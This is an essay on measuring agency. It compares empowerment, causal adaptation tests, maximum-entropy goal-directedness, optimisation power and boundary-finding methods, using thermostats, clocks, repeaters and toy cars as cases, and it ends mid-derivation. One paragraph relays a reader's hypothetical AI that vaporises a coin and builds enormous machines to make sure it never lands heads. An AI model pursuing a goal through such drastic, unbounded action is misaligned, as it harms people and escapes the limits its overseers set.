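The mirror result means that whenever an agent passes the test, its environment passes too. This is reasonable in poker, where the environment is another player. But it also means that if a thermostat is an agent, so is the room it heats, and if a sailor alone at sea is an agent, so is the water. The symmetry remains even if we use potential influence, as long as we consider the same alternatives for both sides.

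The criterion requires only that both flows be above zero. Hadi reports that Mandana Samiei, who attended the seminar, asked whether a difference in their sizes could show which side was causing what. Abel thought the difference might reflect something about the relative capacity of the two systems but was cautious about treating it as evidence of causation.

Very simple devices can also meet the criterion. To prove that plasticity can reach its upper limit, Abel and colleagues use a system that copies each random observation into its next action. This system fails the criterion because it has no effect on what it observes, but it can pass if it is connected in a loop so that its actions affect its later observations.

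Suppose two repeaters pass a bit back and forth. Each one outputs the last bit it received, but flips it one time in ten. If we know only what the first repeater received, we can predict what it will receive next with an 18% chance of error. If we also know what it sent, the chance falls to 10%. The uncertainty drops from 0.68 bits to 0.47, so each exchange adds about 0.21 bits to the repeater's empowerment and, by the same calculation, to its plasticity. The repeaters qualify as agents only because they make errors, since two perfect repeaters would add nothing to either quantity after the first exchange.

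The toy car is a repeater of this kind when somebody is driving it. Radio signals turn its wheels, though not perfectly reliably, and the driver watches where it goes and sends new signals to correct its course. By this criterion, the car becomes an agent when someone starts driving it, although most people would say the driver is the one acting.

Setting a minimum above zero might exclude some of these cases, as well as objects that are influenced only slightly. A clock with a steel pendulum loses about half a second a day for each degree the room warms, because the rod gets longer. The temperature therefore slightly influences the hands, and a sufficiently precise measurement would find positive plasticity. If the clock's chime ever prompts someone to open a window, the clock also influences the temperature. Abel and colleagues give no threshold, and it is hard to see what would justify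 a particular number of bits.

Greater plasticity also does not reliably indicate greater agency. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) presents a method for finding the most plastic behaviour in a fully known environment. A Bellman equation gives the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Here the reward is the mutual information between the next state and the next action, given the current state and action. A direct search must compare $|A|^{|S|}$ combinations of choices for each situation, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of possible next states. With four actions and ten next states, there are over a million combinations. Lucas and Precup reduce the work by grouping equivalent combinations, but their largest test world has only 35 states. They also acknowledge that their equation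 does not fully match the definition based on directed information, since policies with equal value can differ in total plasticity.

In the smallest test, with two states and two actions, the method settled on behaviour with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment. The most plastic system it found was therefore not an agent by the proposed criterion. In the largest test, the system could enter a room where it controlled its movements or one where every move took it to a random place. It chose the random room, where it had the most to respond to but its choices did not affect where it went.

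Relying on directed information also brings back the barometer problem. The needle often falls before it rains, even when the record of past rain doesn't predict the rain. If we treat the needle's position as an action and the rain as an observation, we find directed information from the needle to the rain, and probably some in the other direction. Conditioning on the past removes only the confounders that appear in the record, and air pressure isn't recorded. Channel capacity avoids this mistake when it is interpreted causally. According to Hadi, Abel said that the informational and causal accounts can differ, and that a colleague, Jonathan Richens, had been considering a more explicitly causal version.

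A causal version would exclude the barometer, but the repeaters would still pass, because each does affect the other. The repeaters have no purpose of their own that their responses could serve. Hadi reports that Abel acknowledged that the framework lacks goals and did not yet have a full account of how to add them.

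## The view that an agent must have goals or act for reasons

On the view that agents act for reasons, an agent pursues some outcomes rather than others, and would act differently if its actions had different effects. A person whose light switch started ringing a bell instead of turning on the light would soon stop pressing it to get light. Two repeaters that pass a bit back and forth influence each other, but neither sends its signals because of what they will achieve. If someone rewired the line so that every bit arrived flipped, both would go on following the same rule. On this view, that difference matters more than the amount of influence.

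MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, distinguish options, influence and adaptation, which empowerment tends to conflate. In their example, Mr Jones has options because he can turn his lawn sprinkler on or leave it off. He has influence because watering affects the grass. Causal channel capacity is one way they name to measure this influence. He also adapts, because he waters the grass to make it green and would water less if someone replaced it with a variety that needs less water. They consider adaptation the most important of the three. They also mention other dimensions, such as coherence and self-preservation, which bring the total to ten, and empowerment covers at most two of the ten.

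### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast such a system with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the change will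 go left.

Empowerment doesn't depend on any of this. The capacity from the mouse's moves to its position is 0.19 bits on either kind of ice, and it would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always went right.

The test needs two kinds of variable. Some describe what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's move and its position. Others, called mechanism variables, describe the rules behind these events, such as the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and how often the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one rule, for example by moving the cheese to the left, while holding the others fixed, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. The experimenter then repeats this with the mouse's moves disconnected from their effects, so that it lands on a random side. If the policy responded to the cheese before but no longer does, the mouse was responding because of what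 its moves could achieve.

A similar comparison separates goals from means. A mouse that wants cheese stops responding to changes in the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. The test can therefore identify a system's goals without needing a list of possible goals in advance.

This deals with several cases that caused trouble for plasticity. The repeaters fail because they do not respond to changes in what their signals do. The chess player facing a deterministic program passes because he or she would play differently if they knew the program replied differently. The verdict is also sensible for a toy car and its driver. If someone swaps left and right in the steering, the driver soon learns to turn the other way, while the car responds to its radio signals as before.

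### The thermostat and its designers

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on how much we include in the system. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it is not an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of training an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

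Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is less helpful for deciding whether the thermostat itself is an agent, because the designers do the adapting, much as the mother cat did the warming for her kitten. If the designers' adaptability counts towards the thermostat being an agent, then clockmakers' adaptability should count towards a clock being one, because they would build a different clock if people started reading the hands the other way round.

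In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the same definition but exclude the thermostat outright. They require a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how those actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. The thermostat does only the first, since its designers' knowledge of heating isn't represented inside it.

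A system can also fail the causal test because it never found out about the change. We can tell a person that the heater now cools. A mouse needs repeated trials, and a species may need many generations, so an experimenter who stops too early will get a false negative.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the agents and nothing else, but the proof assumes that agents respond optimally to every change, which no person does. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) show that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, someone who knew the optimal policy under every mixture of local changes could work out the complete causal structure of everything that affects the goal. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find agents, but it may also produce false positives.

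### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Two other tests rely on watching what a system does. Both start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If we consider the two equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

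$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and $M_d$ is the same average over all the fixed rules.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. It did the same when the triangle turned each time it met a wall, although this behaviour could be described as wanting to avoid walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, so the test tolerates some incompetence. When the triangle moved randomly, both explanations fitted badly,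 and the probability that it was a device was 92%.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The third example is a network from the Go program AlphaGo, which picks moves without looking ahead. Its rule is a huge list of numbers, but its goal is simply to win at Go, so it looks like an agent. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a finished network of this kind as an agent, because it wouldn't change its play if the rules of Go changed. They also object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

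### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between two categories with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a known utility function $U$, which says how good each outcome is, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

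Here $D$ is a decision, $|D|$ is the number of options and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when deciding. $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies. For each average utility the system could achieve, it contains the most random policy or policies that achieve it. This gives predictions for competent and incompetent pursuers of the same goal without assuming anything else about them. We then pick the model policy that best predicts the system's real actions, and subtract the score we would have got by guessing from its score.

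Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the score is 0.28 bits. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the score is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.) If the goal is unknown, we can search through a class of utility functions and keep the highest score.

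MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero if a system's decisions can't affect anything its supposed goal depends on. But if they can, the amount of influence may hardly matter. On the icy floor, a mouse that always goes right gets the full 1 bit of MEG, even though its moves have a capacity of only 0.19 bits.

A policy's MEG score is lower when the goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues measured the MEG of the best policy for reaching a goal region in a windy grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to two, the score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 in natural-logarithm units, because reaching the region was now weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it.

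MEG conflicts with the causal test because it gives a policy that does as badly as possible by some goal the same score as one that does as well as possible. If we treat each switching decision separately, the thermostat scores 1 bit with its heater, and still scores 1 bit after someone installs the cooler and the thermostat drives the room away from the chosen temperature. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG under such interventions as future work. They also object that the causal test's verdict can depend on whether somebody has labelled a variable as a mechanism, even if the underlying causal model is the same.

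### Many reachable outcomes or a few

Capacity grows with the number of outcomes a system can reach, but a system with a goal tries to bring about only a few of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure of this narrowing. We rank the possible outcomes by preference, count those at least as good as the one that happened, and divide by the total. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes requires 2 bits of optimisation power.

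We can compare optimisation power with empowerment using the walker on the open grid, which can reach 61 cells in five steps. If we count only those cells and the walker ends on its favourite, its optimisation power is $\log_2 61$, or 5.93 bits, the same as its empowerment. If it ends on its tenth favourite, its optimisation power is 2.61 bits. In a deterministic world like this one, empowerment is the most optimisation power the walker could show.

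A system with vast control can also have a goal too simple to reveal that control. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin shouldn't land heads. The AI could vaporise the coin and build enormous machines to check that it was gone, and still score about 1 bit. Other readers objected that wealth and power, not just intelligence, produce unlikely successes.

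In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) identifies optimisation by convergence rather than by unlikely results. An *optimising system* tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Builders working on a house are an example, because they will rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight. Billiard balls and satellites don't qualify, because a small push permanently changes where they go.

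A ball in a valley does qualify, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever we put it. Here convergence rules out capacity, because if every push within the valley leads to the same resting place, whoever pushes the ball has zero empowerment over where it ends up.

Flint doesn't claim that every optimising system is an agent. A tree grows back towards its full size after losing branches, but no part of it optimises the rest. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a new target. Changing a few numbers in its memory can send a robot somewhere else, but no change that small will redirect the ball. Kenton and colleagues consider the proposal insightful but point out that it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent.

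### Rules that change themselves

Behaviour can mislead, so Kagan and colleagues look at how a system processes information. They sort systems into three classes and propose that only those in Class III can be agents.

A Class I system has no memory and passes its input on without changing it in kind, perhaps with some amplification and noise. Someone who knew how the system worked could recover the input from the output. Kagan and colleagues include Rube Goldberg machines, however elaborate, and simple reflexes. A Class II system transforms its input in a way that can't be undone, and may have memory, but its rule stays fixed. In a Class III system the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

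$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t)$$

$I_t$ is the input, $R_t$ the response and $\varepsilon_t$ noise. $\mathcal{T}_t$ is the current rule, and $\mathcal{G}$ updates it after each response.

They illustrate the difference by simulating a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. When they applied a regularly alternating voltage to an ideal memristor and plotted current against voltage, the curve formed a loop, which is a sign of memory. It retraced the same loop each time, so the component belongs in Class II. They then added a mechanism that adjusts the memristor's sensitivity according to its recent activity. This made the loop drift and change shape, so the modified version belongs in Class III.

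The thermostat doesn't fit this scheme neatly. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" also means switching fully on or off. By their own definition, neither seems to belong in Class I, because we can't recover the exact temperature from the fact that the heating is on. Their simulated thermostat is odder still, because it follows a fixed schedule whatever its input, like a timer. None of this affects the verdict, because a thermostat with a fixed rule isn't in Class III on any reading.

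Kagan and colleagues treat the condition as necessary at most, and the modified memristor is a good reason to do so. The memristor adjusts to its own activity regardless of what its output achieves, so it would fail the causal test. Whether the condition is even necessary is debatable, because AlphaGo's network fails it, as would an animal whose responses were fixed but excellent.

### What the tests give on the five cases

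Some verdicts below come from the works that propose the tests, and the others follow from applying the tests to the simplest description of each case.

| Case | Causal test | Agent or device | MEG | Optimising system | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Device | Zero | Yes | No |
| Clock | No | Device | Depends on the goal variable | No | No |
| Thermostat | Only with its designers | Borderline | High | Yes, with the room | No |
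| Idle toy car | No | Depends on the list of goals | Depends on the goal variable | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Agent | Positive | Yes | Yes |

The stone qualifies as an optimising system if its hill ends in a valley, but its MEG is zero because it has no alternative actions for a goal to predict. The clock and the idle car don't converge on anything. If we move the clock's hands forward, it stays wrong, and if we move the car, it stays where we put it.

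MEG is vulnerable to the timetable error. Suppose an investigator treats the displayed hour as the clock's decision and people's punctuality as its goal. Showing the right hour is the only policy that serves this goal perfectly, so the clock gets the maximum score, again 3.58 bits. The causal test avoids this error because when daylight saving time starts and everybody's appointments move by an hour, an ordinary clock doesn't adjust until someone resets it.

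### Whether goals can be read into anything

Defenders of empowerment can reply that goals are too easy to find. Yudkowsky himself asks how we know, when 30 coin flips land in some random-looking order, that a mind didn't want exactly that order. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, if we allow enough utility functions. They recommend measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as where the actions lead.

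That precaution doesn't solve the problem of the idle car. Suppose the car has the walker's five moves and its position is the goal variable. A utility function that rewards the car for being where it is correctly predicts that it will stay put at every step. The car therefore gets the maximum score of $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits per step.

The comparison between agents and devices has a similar weakness. If the four balloons are the only possible goals, a car that never moves is clearly a device. But we could add staying put to the possible moves, and staying on the starting square to the possible goals. After 25 steps without movement, the formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for their grid would then give a probability of over 99% that the car is an agent. This is because the agent explanation divides its probability among only five goals, while the device explanation divides it among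 a great many rules. Giving more weight to simple rules could reverse the result, but the verdict would then depend on how we weigh simple rules against simple goals.

Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal only if stating it and then using it to predict behaviour takes less information than describing the behaviour directly. The coin fails this test because specifying the order that the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. The car fails too, since "it wants to stay there" is no shorter than "it stays there". Goals become useful when we can't predict a system's individual steps but can predict where it will end up, as with someone who finds another way to the station when the road is closed.

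These tests also need more than a recording of the system's behaviour. MEG requires being able to run different policies in the system's environment, and *Agents and Devices* requires a model of that environment to work out the best actions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) uses a policy's internal workings, which are not always accessible. But empowerment needs interventions too. Its advantage over MEG and *Agents and Devices* is that it doesn't need a class of goals.

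The causal test doesn't need one either, and it rejects the idle car, so it is harder for a defender of empowerment to dismiss. But testing for adaptation takes more work than measuring capacity. As well as setting the actions and recording what follows, we have to change what the actions do and give the system a fair chance to find out. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the result still depends on which variables we include. If we leave the driver out of the model of a moving toy car, for example, the wheels may appear to be making the decisions.

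## Whether the answer depends on how the system is described

The result of the causal test depends on how we describe the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency has this weakness, because somebody must first choose a frame and the choice is arbitrary. If they are right, no program can find agents unless a person first tells it how to divide up the world.

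### Four choices before any measurement

Abel and colleagues take the four conditions for agency in turn and look for a prior choice in each.

To treat an agent as an individual, we have to choose where it ends. The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, we could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers. The best policy for the program can depend on which boundary we choose.

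Whether a system counts as the source of its action depends on which causal variables the model includes. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own fall, but a model that leaves out the ball can't show this.

Defining agents by their goals requires a rule for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. We can dismiss these goals by preferring simple or useful explanations, but that preference is another choice about how to describe the system.

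Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count. A system that follows a fixed rule, with a different action for each input, is adaptive if we count changes in its actions but not if we count only changes in the rule.

Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a precise definition of frames, and a formal proof, to later work. Their conclusion covers every measurement of agency, but for the source of action and for adaptivity they claim only that some or many systems get different verdicts in different frames. A proof would have to close this gap. Even if measuring agency requires choosing a frame, the choice need not be arbitrary. A doctor has to choose where to put a thermometer, but some places, such as under the tongue, are better than others.

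### What the frame does to empowerment

Empowerment doesn't require a choice about goals or adaptation, because its formula has no term for either. It does require choosing an output variable, a time horizon and a resolution. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), which compares control with the energy it requires, therefore treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a system and its environment.

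Bohr's stick shows how the boundary between agent and surroundings affects empowerment. Suppose the person in the chair uses a stick to press one of two bell buttons across the room, and one time in ten the tip lands on the wrong button. If the stick belongs to the surroundings, the actions are hand movements, and their capacity to determine which bell rings is 0.53 bits. If the stick belongs to the person, the actions are positions of the tip, and the capacity is 1 bit, even though nothing in the room has changed. If the person puts the stick down, empowerment over the bells falls to zero, as it should, because the physical situation has changed. In general, when all the influence passes along a chain, moving the boundary outwards along it can raise the capacity to affect a given outcome but can't lower it.

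Empowerment can give stranger results depending on what we count as an action. Suppose a weathercock shows eight wind directions. If we treat the wind's direction as its action, the wind has an empowerment of $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, over the weathercock, slightly more than the thermostat's 2.81 bits over the room. This is the clock's timetable error again, and reading the channel causally doesn't prevent it here either.

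As an example for the output variable, suppose that in one second the toy car can drive forwards, backwards, left or right, or stay put. Each driving move takes it to a different spot and uses the same amount of charge.

| Output variable | What the five moves can produce | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the floor | Five different positions | 2.32 bits |
| Battery level, on a gauge that registers one second of driving | Two different readings | 1 bit |
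| Whether it is raining outside | The same chance of rain after every move | 0 bits |

Recording position and battery level together gives 2.32 bits again, because the car's final position also shows whether it drove. If the gauge shows only whole percentages, the battery level alone gives much less than 1 bit. Each percentage point lasts for twelve seconds of driving, so if we don't know how close the battery is to the next one, the capacity is about 0.05 bits.

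The last row isn't evidence against the car being an agent, since a person can't change the weather in a second either. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about Mr Jones and his lawn. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be able to walk around the garden.

We could prevent these false zeros by taking everything outside the system as the output variable. Throwing away detail never increases capacity, so the result is at least as high as it would be for any narrower output measured at the same moment. But this choice counts even the slightest effect, such as the air that the car's wheels push aside, and it doesn't help us decide where the system ends or what its actions are.

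### Changed numbers and changed verdicts

A change of frame is harmless if it changes the amount of empowerment but not whether something counts as an agent. For example, the person has positive empowerment over the bells whether we treat the stick as part of the person or part of the room. The definition has a problem if changing the frame changes what counts as an agent, especially when a sensible investigator might use either frame.

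By this standard, the verdict on the person is much more secure than the verdict on the car. The person's empowerment is zero only if we choose an unsuitable output, such as the weather one second from now. For the car, two reasonable choices give different verdicts: it passes if we measure its position but fails if we use its own radio receiver, as the original definition of empowerment requires.

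Changes in the measured empowerment are harmless only if the threshold for agency is zero. If an agent needed at least 0.75 bits, whether the person with the stick counted as one would depend on whether we treated the stick as part of the person. Rankings also depend on the description. The car's empowerment over its position was 5.93 bits over five steps, compared with the thermostat's 2.81 bits over an hour. But if we measure the car's battery level instead, the five steps have only six distinguishable outcomes, so the car's empowerment is 2.58 bits, which is lower than the thermostat's.

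Someone still has to choose which frames count, even if the results from different frames are combined. Requiring positive empowerment in only one frame makes the wind and the clock agents, while requiring it in every frame excludes the person, who has zero empowerment in the frame involving the weather.

### Finding the boundary instead of choosing it

If a system's own behaviour reveals its boundary, nobody has to choose one. Several research programmes have tried to find boundaries in this way.

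One of them uses *Markov blankets*, which Judea Pearl introduced as a tool for statistical inference. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

$$p(s,z\mid b)=p(s\mid b)\,p(z\mid b)$$

Here $z$ is the inside, $b$ is the blanket and $s$ is the outside. The usual example of a blanket is a cell's membrane. In simple cases we can divide the blanket into a part that affects the outside and a part that affects the inside. The first would serve as actions and the second as observations, which are what we need to calculate empowerment.

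Blankets are everywhere, which suits a theory meant to apply to everything but means that having one doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) points out that every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain more dimensions, if we allow "soft" blankets that don't completely seal off the inside.

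Beck and Ramstead therefore add a preference for simplicity. Their algorithm labels each element of a system as inside, boundary or outside, allows the labels to change over time, and searches for the labelling that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They tested it on a simulated Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. The most common solution treated the moving balls as the object and the still ones as its environment. In the second most common, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both match ways people see the toy, so the algorithm seems to find something real, but it doesn't find a unique boundary.

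The investigators also made some choices in advance, such as allowing up to 11 objects for a simulated cell, of which the algorithm used five. The algorithm can also find things that aren't agents, such as a flame moving along a fuse. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and data compression, not that they have metaphysical significance. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to critics of Markov blankets, likewise defends an instrumentalist reading, in which such models are useful tools that need not describe nature literally.

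Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look instead for things that carry information from their past into their future. If $X_n$ is the state of a candidate system at step $n$ and $E_n$ is the state of its environment, they define three quantities:

$$A^*=I(X_{n+1};X_n),\quad A=I(X_{n+1};X_n\mid E_n),\quad nC=I(X_{n+1};E_n\mid X_n)$$

Organismal individuality is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Colonial individuality is how much the system's present state improves a prediction of that next state from the environment alone. A third measure is how much the environment improves a prediction from the system alone. To look for a boundary, we move variables from the environment into the system and see whether individuality rises.

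Suppose a clock is equally likely to show any of the twelve hours. Each hour determines the next, so its organismal individuality is 3.58 bits. Two such clocks in different houses, showing unrelated times, have 7.17 bits when treated as one system. Krakauer and colleagues show that neither kind of individuality ever falls as the system grows. They conclude that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size, so the boundary would depend partly on the penalty chosen. A later application, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, stops enlarging the system when any addition would make it a worse predictor of its own future, which presumably also needs some correction for size.

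The search is also large. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* counts $2^n-2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a system and an environment, which is over a billion for 30 variables. Someone has to supply those variables and a time scale. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an earlier version of the theory, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that they had not explained how to identify the best variables, and that the wrong time scale could hide the regularities they were looking for. They hoped that the search for individuals would itself favour the right choices.

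A fixed set of variables is a poor description of something that moves. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a shape called a glider occupies different cells as it travels across the grid. In 2016 Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani therefore proposed looking for agents among patterns that extend over space and time. By their criterion, a pattern holds together if, however it is divided into parts, it is more probable than those parts would be together if they were independent. For example, if two cells are each on half the time, and always at the same time, the probability that both are on is 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent. Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) examines such patterns, and their actions and perceptions, in small artificial systems.

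Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action without a list of motors. A pattern acts if a different one could have been in the same place, with the same surroundings, and would have looked different a moment later. They also describe how to extract actions from a system whose boundary we already know, by grouping together all the internal states that have the same effect on the environment. Each group is one action. This is progress for empowerment because we don't have to choose the boundary and the actions separately.

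But Biehl and Polani call the set of patterns that count as entities "a largely independent choice". They also worry that random events would qualify as actions, and they rely on the choice of entities, or on a definition of goal-directedness that they don't yet have, to exclude them. The clock also seems to act by their definition, if it could have shown a different hour with everything else in the room the same.

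The most recent attempt, Doubrovinski's *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), concerns grid worlds like the Game of Life. Doubrovinski considers all regions at once and follows what happens when an experimenter disturbs them. Two identical gliders contain the same information, but they are separate individuals if disturbing one doesn't affect the other. A region is autonomous if some later region reflects every change made inside it and almost none of the changes made just around it. The results stay the same under a wide class of recodings, apart from small shifts in the thresholds, so this method removes some of the dependence on description.

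It still takes as given which states an experimenter can set independently. For empowerment, this means assuming what the actions are. Some worlds may also have no preferred boundary. Under the parity rule, a cell switches on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on. Doubrovinski proves that autonomy can't distinguish between regions of the same shape in a world with this rule.

Adding a wall doesn't easily solve this. If the wall is made of ordinary cells, random disturbances will break it. If it is built into the rules of the world, the regions it encloses follow from the rules alone. Doubrovinski suggests that the wall must be able to repair itself, and leaves how to construct such a world as an open problem. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) similarly defines autonomy in terms of a system regenerating the constraints that constitute it. This criterion includes cells and excludes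 the clock and the toy car, but it also excludes most robots.

### Relative but objective, like velocity

Another reply is that we choose the frame, but this doesn't make the result subjective. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. Tsiokos likewise denies that empowerment's dependence on the chosen outputs and horizons is "an arbitrary observer effect", because those choices specify which layer of the world we are describing. Two investigators who use the same frame should get the same capacity.

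This is a good answer to Kagan and colleagues, who feared that agency would become a matter of the observer's perspective. But empowerment, unlike velocity, has no general rule for converting a value from one description to another. If we know the passenger's speed in the carriage and the speed of the train, we can work out the passenger's speed relative to the ground. For empowerment, we can usually get only an inequality, such as the rule that a less detailed output can't give a higher value.

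A bigger problem is that the passenger is moving or still only relative to a frame of reference. If agency is like velocity, the question "Is this an agent?" has no answer until somebody chooses a frame, and a program that looks for agents will produce a different list for each frame. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a system's empowerment is objective, but not the claim that its status as an agent is.

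### Choosing the frame that predicts best

Abel and colleagues suggest applying Dennett's test of usefulness to frames as well as goals, so that we rank frames by how well they predict or explain what happens.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply this idea to groups. They count a group as one agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their main example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic predicts the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims for the reward, but together they behave as if they did. To prevent investigators from simply inventing group agents, they require the one-agent description to be faithful to the causal relationships in the detailed one.

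They also deal with empty goals. Anything counts as a perfect agent if every outcome satisfies its supposed goal equally. Describing it this way leads to no false predictions, but no useful ones either. They therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the rules that govern the rest of the system, which excludes the rock that supposedly wants to be a rock.

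Prediction also gives us a reason not to call the wind an agent, since treating its direction as a choice doesn't improve the forecast. But how useful a frame is depends on what we want to predict and on how much we can measure and calculate. An engineer who wants to know when the toy car's battery will run out needs a different frame from a child who wants to know where the car will go.

We also judge predictions by what happens, while empowerment depends on what could happen. Suppose we record the idle car for an hour. The simplest frame that predicts the recording treats the car as a stationary object with no actions, so its empowerment is zero, which gives the verdict most people would expect. But if the person sits still in the chair for an hour, the method gives the same verdict. To tell them apart, we would need to record for longer or do something the person might respond to, such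 as ringing the doorbell.

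## Whether to count what a system could do or what it does

A recording shows only what the idle toy car and the person in the chair did. Channel capacity measures what each could do, but the car gets the same score whether a skilled driver has the remote control, a program is picking moves at random, or nobody is driving.

Capdepuy therefore calls empowerment a potential quantity, distinct from the information the system actually sends. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, make a similar distinction for causes in general. Capacity measures "potential" influence, while mutual information under the inputs that actually occur measures "factual" influence. They prefer the factual kind because capacity gives weight to inputs that occur rarely or never, and sparse data provide little evidence about the effects of such inputs.

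If we count only realised influence, the idle car scores zero, as expected, because it never does anything different. But a controller also scores zero if its actions follow entirely from what it has observed, and a good controller may well work that way.

### A thermostat that has to fail in order to count

Suppose a thermostat can turn a heater on or off in a room where the reading is either cold or warm. At each step it should turn the heater on if the last reading was cold and off if it was warm, but with probability $e$ it does the opposite. The next reading is warm with probability 0.9 if the heater is on, and cold with probability 0.9 if it is off. What follows is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published result.

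Let $h(p)$ be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability $p$ will happen:

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

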